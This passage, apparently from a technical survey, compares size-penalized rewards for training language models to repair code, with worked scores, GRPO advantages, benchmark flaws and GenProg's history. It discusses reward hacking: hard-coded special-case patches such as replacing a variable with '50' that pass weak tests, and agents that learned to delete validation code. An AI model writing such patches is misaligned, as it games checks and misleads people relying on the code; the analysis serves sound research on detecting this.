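To measure the effect of the training, the researchers compared three versions of the refiner. The figures are averages over the four systems, which resolved an average of 325 issues before any shortening.

| Refiner | Issues resolved | Changed lines, compared with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 293 | +37% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 276 | +15% |
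| After fine-tuning and DPO | 332 | +4% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the patches shorter but broke more of them. DPO more than made up for the loss and shortened the patches further.

The paper says DPO taught the refiner not to cut too much by showing it patches it had cut too aggressively. But every rejected patch in the training pairs was larger than the developer's, which doesn't fit that explanation. More likely, many of the rejected patches were also wrong, so the pairs taught the refiner to prefer correct fixes as well as short ones. Testing the rejected patches would settle this.

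The method also works with smaller models, though less reliably. With a refiner based on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4, Agentless resolved 19 more issues, but Moatless resolved 24 fewer.

### Do maintainers reject patches for their scope?

Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reject many patches that pass the tests, but it is unclear how often scope is the reason. The best evidence is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five models, without telling them the source of each patch.

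The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or the code quality was poor. Poor quality included verbose code, bad style, and ignoring the project's conventions. An over-edited patch could be rejected for breaking other code or for poor quality, so the study can't show how many patches failed because they changed too much.

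GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. That fits the earlier findings that OpenAI's models of that period rewrote more code, but poor style could also explain the lower quality.

The maintainers' decisions also don't account for the kind of clutter that produced the most extreme patch sizes in the survey. METR told them to ignore leftover debugging files in the first few patches and removed such files from the rest, because nobody had told the agents to delete them. The maintainers could request changes, but the agents couldn't revise their patches in response, as human contributors usually can. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches.

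Luo and colleagues cite older research on patches written by people, which found that reviewers often object to irrelevant or mixed changes rather than to size alone. If this also holds for patches written by models, reviewers might accept a long but focused patch more readily than a short one with an unrelated change. The obvious next step would be to have maintainers review the same patches before and after RECAP shortens them.

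### Known flaws in the benchmark

All of these results depend on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped using in February 2026 because some tests were faulty and models had seen some of the answers. Both problems affect measurements of patch size.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check their own change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. The survey measured only patches that passed. If strict tests reject solutions that differ from the developer's, the patches that pass will tend to resemble the developer's more than a model's usual patches do.

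How often this happens is uncertain. OpenAI's audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so the high rate of flaws it found may not hold for the whole benchmark. For 27 issues, METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests. It found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix, but the sample was small and not random.

Tests can also be too weak. If RECAP removes an important check that no test covers, the benchmark still counts the shorter patch as a success.

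Memorization is a bigger concern for RECAP. The issues and their fixes were public long before Qwen3.5 appeared, so the refiner's original training data may have included some of the developers' patches. A refiner that has memorized a fix can both shorten a patch to the developer's size and repair one that failed, as RECAP often did. Memorization alone can't explain the results, because Qwen3.5-27B without RECAP's training could have memorized the same patches and did much worse. But training a model to produce developers' patches could also make it better at recalling them, and only a test on issues newer than the model could rule that out.

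## One set of repairs scored under each reward

Researchers tried these rewards on different models, bugs and languages, so their published results are hard to compare. Scoring the same few answers under every reward makes the differences easier to see. The example here is a longer relative of `count_passes`, 20 lines long with 100 tokens in its body. It cleans up a list of scores, then counts those that reach a cutoff. One line compares each score with `limit`, a default of 60, when it should use the `cutoff` that the caller chose:

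```python
        if s >= limit:
```

All the tests use a cutoff of 50. In one, the faulty function receives the scores 40, 50 and 60 and returns 1 instead of 2.

### Five answers

Suppose a model gives these five answers, with sizes measured as edit distances from the faulty function:

| Answer | Characters | Tokens | Lines | Tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal fix: `limit` becomes `cutoff` | 6 | 1 | 1 | pass | yes |
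| Same fix, plus `total` renamed to `count` on four other lines | 22 | 5 | 5 | pass | yes |
| Full rewrite, keeping only the `def` line | 350 | 80 | 19 | pass | yes |
| Code returned unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | fail | no |
| Special case: `limit` becomes `50` | 5 | 1 | 1 | pass | no |

The minimal fix is also the reference patch. The rewrite's sizes are invented, assuming it is as long as the original.

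The special case passes the tests only because they all use a cutoff of 50. With a cutoff of 60, it wrongly counts a score of 55, a mistake the faulty function did not make.

### The scores

PRepair is scored here with its main settings, a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty coefficient of 0.05. Four of the five answers pass, which just meets the threshold, so the penalty applies. The "Subtractive" reward, from Zhu and colleagues, is 0.1 minus the excess edit distance for answers that pass and −0.2 for those that fail. For CROCODIL, Python code counts as building if it loads without a syntax error, and the unchanged code passes all the old tests.

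| Answer | Tests-only | PRepair | Subtractive | CROCODIL | SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal fix | 1 | 0.984 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Fix with renames | 1 | 0.978 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Full rewrite | 1 | 0.958 | −0.69 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Special case | 1 | 0.984 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The fix with renames shows how the numbers come about:

- PRepair: the passing answers change 1, 5, 19 and 1 lines, so five lines is slightly below their average of 6.5. The penalty is 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.022.
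- Subtractive: the answer changes 5 of 100 tokens and the reference patch changes 1, so the reward is 0.1 − (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.06.
- CROCODIL: the sizes are 23 × 6 = 138 for the answer and 7 × 2 = 14 for the reference patch. The reward is 1/(1 + 0.33 × 138/14) = 0.24.
- SWE-RL: the reference patch has 48 characters. If the renames bring the answer's patch to 192, the similarity is 2 × 48/(48 + 192) = 0.40.

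(For the rewrite, the SWE-RL score assumes a patch of 912 characters that contains all of the reference patch in pieces.)

The tests-only reward gives all four passing answers the same score. PRepair ranks them by size, but their scores stay close together and far above that of the unchanged code. The subtractive reward ranks the correct rewrite below the unchanged code. CROCODIL ranks both the rewrite and the fix with renames below the unchanged code, although a reviewer would probably accept the renames reluctantly. SWE-RL ranks the unchanged code last and the special case second.

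No reward identifies the special case as wrong. CROCODIL even prefers it to the correct fix, because `50` is shorter than `cutoff`.

### From scores to training

Similar rankings can have quite different effects once GRPO turns the scores into advantages. If the five answers form one group, the advantages are:

| Answer | PRepair | CROCODIL |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal fix | +0.52 | +0.92 |
| Fix with renames | +0.50 | −0.78 |
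| Full rewrite | +0.45 | −1.54 |
| Unchanged | −2.00 | +0.38 |
| Special case | +0.52 | +1.02 |

With PRepair, training on this group mainly discourages the model from returning the code unchanged and does little to discourage the rewrite. If a second minimal fix replaced the unchanged code, every answer would pass and the advantages would spread out, to +0.65 for each minimal fix and the special case, −0.02 for the fix with renames and −1.93 for the rewrite.

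Under CROCODIL's reward, training on this group discourages large edits from the start, including two correct ones, and slightly encourages returning the code unchanged. That reward would suit a model that already solves nearly everything but rewrites too much, because it would seldom return the code unchanged. PRepair's reward is safer for a model that often fails.

### What a designer has to choose

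A size-based reward needs something to compare an edit's size with. PRepair uses the model's other passing answers, so it needs no reference patch. The other size-based rewards use a known correct change. CROCODIL divides by the size of that change, which makes its reward very sensitive to edit size when the known change is tiny. Here, four renames reduce the reward from 0.75 to 0.24. If the developer's fix had changed 60 characters on three lines, the same renames would have reduced it only to 0.55. The renames lower the subtractive reward by 0.04 in either case, if the function is equally long.

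The unit matters too. The four renames change only four tokens, so the subtractive reward hardly notices them, while PRepair counts four extra lines.

A designer also has to decide whether an edit must pass its tests before its size counts toward the reward. PRepair and the subtractive reward require this, but CROCODIL doesn't, which is why the unchanged code scores 0.59. If CROCODIL's product were set to 0 whenever a test failed, the correct rewrite would rank above the unchanged code, with 0.01 against 0. But their advantages would be −1.01 and −1.02, so training would discourage the correct rewrite almost as much as the unchanged code.

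Subtracting a size penalty can push a working answer's score below a failed one's, as it does with the rewrite here. A gated product, which multiplies by a closeness score, can't do that, but it can give large working answers scores so close to 0 that they hardly differ from those of failed answers. PRepair avoids both problems by limiting the penalty to 0.05, but this leaves a weak preference for small edits until every attempt passes.

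Under the subtractive reward, the score given to failures affects whether the model does better by rewriting the code or by leaving it unchanged. When a failure scores −0.2, the unchanged code is 0.07 below this group's average and the rewrite is 0.56 below it. If a failure scored −1, the unchanged code would be 0.71 below the average and the rewrite 0.40 below it. The rewrite would then score higher than the unchanged code, though still lower than smaller fixes.

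### Small wrong patches before language models

The special case is an old problem in automatic program repair. GenProg, a system from before the era of language models, repaired C programs by making random changes and keeping the versions that passed more tests. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct patches for only two of the defects.

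Part of the problem was the software that ran the tests. Some tests checked only that the program exited with code 0, the usual signal for success, and ignored its output. For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch produced the right output even on the tests' own inputs.

Most of the patches that did produce the right output on those inputs were also wrong. Of 110 such patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion. They removed a line or a block, or inserted a `return` or `exit` that skipped the code after it. If a program crashes while handling an option and no test checks the option's result, deleting the code for that option stops the crash. Qi and colleagues found that such deletions removed useful features and introduced security holes.

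The researchers built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to show how little a patch had to do to pass the tests. Its patches passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, and were correct for three, compared with two.

Earlier papers had asked why GenProg could fix bugs with simple patches when developers had needed complex ones. According to Qi and colleagues, the simple patches were wrong, and the developers' patches were complex because the defects required it. In another study, developers found GenProg's patches easier to maintain than patches written by people. Qi and colleagues point out that the study gives no indication of whether any of the developers noticed that the patches were incorrect. The present research faces a similar risk, since a patch can be small and easy to review because it leaves out the hard part.

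GenProg's results show that many small, wrong patches can pass weak tests. They don't show that size penalties cause wrong patches, because GenProg had no training reward that favoured small edits.

When Qi and colleagues reran the repair system GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, using tests that exposed the errors, it produced no patches. The correct fixes may have required changes it couldn't make. Its search also had little guidance, because the faulty program usually failed only one test and a partial fix seldom improved the count. By contrast, *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, a 2019 study of automatic repair, cites an experiment on 998 bugs in which test suites that covered more of the code led to better patches. Language models can often write the correct fix, so unlike GenProg, they should usually still be able to find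 a patch that passes stronger tests.

### Passing without solving the task

Current models also write patches that pass their tests without being correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examined patches by three systems that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, instead of only the test files the developers had touched, between 7.2% and 8.4% of these patches turned out to be wrong. This lowered the systems' success rates by 4.5 percentage points on average. These figures include wrong patches of every size, so they are only a rough guide to how often small wrong patches pass, and even the full set of tests may miss some.

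The LeetCode check by Chai and colleagues is more reassuring because it rejected very few passing repairs. But those repairs were for short programs, for which good tests are easier to write. They also came from finished models, whereas training reinforces whatever earns a reward, as it did with the agents that learned to remove validation code.

Agents increasingly write their own tests while they repair code, and a developer might want to use these tests in a reward. Benchmarks usually accept a generated test if it fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference patch. The test with scores 40, 50 and 60 meets both conditions but still accepts `if s >= 50:`. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore adds a harder check, which measures whether generated tests accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones, using patches that coding agents wrote for 619 tasks.

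### Why a size penalty needs stronger tests

A tests-only reward gives a special case and a correct fix the same credit, and adding a size penalty favors whichever is smaller. For a one-token bug, the correct fix is usually at least as small, so the penalty does little harm. As the correct fix gets larger, the penalty becomes more likely to favor the special case.

Suppose another bug in the 100-token function requires 30 token changes on six lines, and a special case that changes five tokens on one line passes the same weak tests. If PRepair's group contains four of each, the special cases get an advantage of +1 and the correct fixes get −1. With a tests-only reward, all eight would get 0, so it is the size penalty that trains the model towards the wrong patch.

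The subtractive reward has the same problem even though it takes the size of the reference patch into account. The special case has an excess of 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25, so it earns 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, while the correct fix earns 0.10. Counting any negative excess as 0 would remove the bonus, and both would earn 0.10. Zhu and colleagues needed this change less because their planted bugs take few tokens to fix, but their training programs contain up to ten bugs each. A model that leaves one unfixed earns slightly more if no test catches it.

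CROCODIL also gives a higher reward to an edit smaller than the developer's. SWE-RL's reward works better on this larger bug, since a one-line special case shares little text with a six-line patch. It works less well on short fixes, where right and wrong patches look alike.

Stronger tests can turn the size penalty into an advantage. Go back to the original bug and add a test with scores 65 and 75 and a cutoff of 70, which should return 1. No single number in place of `limit` passes both tests. A special case now has to look something like this:

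```python
        if s >= (50 if cutoff == 50 else 70):
```

This special case changes nine tokens, and its subtractive reward falls to about 0.03, while the minimal fix still changes one token and gets a reward of 0.10. Each further test with a new cutoff lengthens the special case but not the correct fix. With enough varied tests, the smallest passing edit is therefore more likely to be the correct one.

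Before adding a size penalty, a team could look for this problem by keeping some tests out of the reward. If edits shrink during training while the pass rate on those tests falls, the model is probably learning special cases. The reserved tests have to use different inputs, because a second test with a cutoff of 50 would not catch `if s >= 50:` either.

A size penalty can also prevent some errors by replacing some poorly tested rewrites with smaller edits, though some of those edits may be special cases. None of the experiments described so far measured which effect is larger.

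### When a large edit is right

The answer with four renames is an over-edit only because the task was to fix a bug. If the request had been to rename `total` to `count`, changing those four lines would have been the task. Refactoring, which changes how code is organized but not what it does, often requires large edits, and so does adding a feature. Zhu and colleagues cover neither in their work.

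Most of these rewards fail on refactoring because the code's behaviour should stay the same. The unchanged code already passes every test, so a gate that requires passing tests no longer excludes it. If the task were only the rename, with no bug to fix, the subtractive reward would give the renamed code 0.10 and the unchanged code 0.14. With PRepair, in a group of four correct renames and four unchanged copies, the copies would get +1 and the renames −1, so the model would learn to return the code unchanged.

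CROCODIL's experiments provide little evidence about such tasks, because Zhong and colleagues left out tasks that the original code already passed. Of the five rewards, only SWE-RL's gives 0 to unchanged code and 1 to an exact copy of the developer's refactoring.

Adding a check that fails on the unchanged code would make the gate work again for the other rewards. The check could verify that the old name no longer appears after a rename, or that only one copy is left after a refactoring that merges duplicated code. However, somebody has to write a suitable check for each kind of refactoring.

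New features are easier to handle because they usually come with tests that fail on the old code. CROCODIL and the subtractive reward also allow for the size of the developer's change. PRepair doesn't penalise a whole group for being large, but it still favours the answer with the fewest lines. This could lead a model to leave out error handling that the feature needs but the tests don't check.

One remedy is to penalize edits that are much smaller than the reference as well as those that are larger. The subtractive reward would then subtract the absolute value of the excess, so the unchanged code in the rename example would score 0.06 and the correct rename 0.10. This would remove the incentive to do nothing, but it would also penalize a clever fix that is shorter than the developer's. A more forgiving version would apply no penalty within a range, such as half to twice the reference size.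 Neither version would account for which lines the model changed.

To address that, the task could list the lines or functions the model may change, and the penalty would count only edits outside that scope. The four renames would be penalized when the task is to fix the bug, because the scope would be one line, but not when the task requests the rename, because the scope would include those four lines. Zhan and colleagues' reward for editing the lines a fix needs is already close to this for bugs.

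For tasks from a project's history, the scope could be the lines the developer changed, but as in SWE-RL's reward, those lines may include cleanup or rule out a good alternative. A scope that is too narrow can cause under-editing. If renaming a function requires a change in a file outside the scope, the penalty discourages the edit that keeps the program working.

The reward also has to match the actual task, which may differ from its label. Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 supposed defects in the GenProg benchmark were deliberate changes to what the program did. A reward that treated these as bugs with small fixes would have wrongly pushed a model toward small edits.
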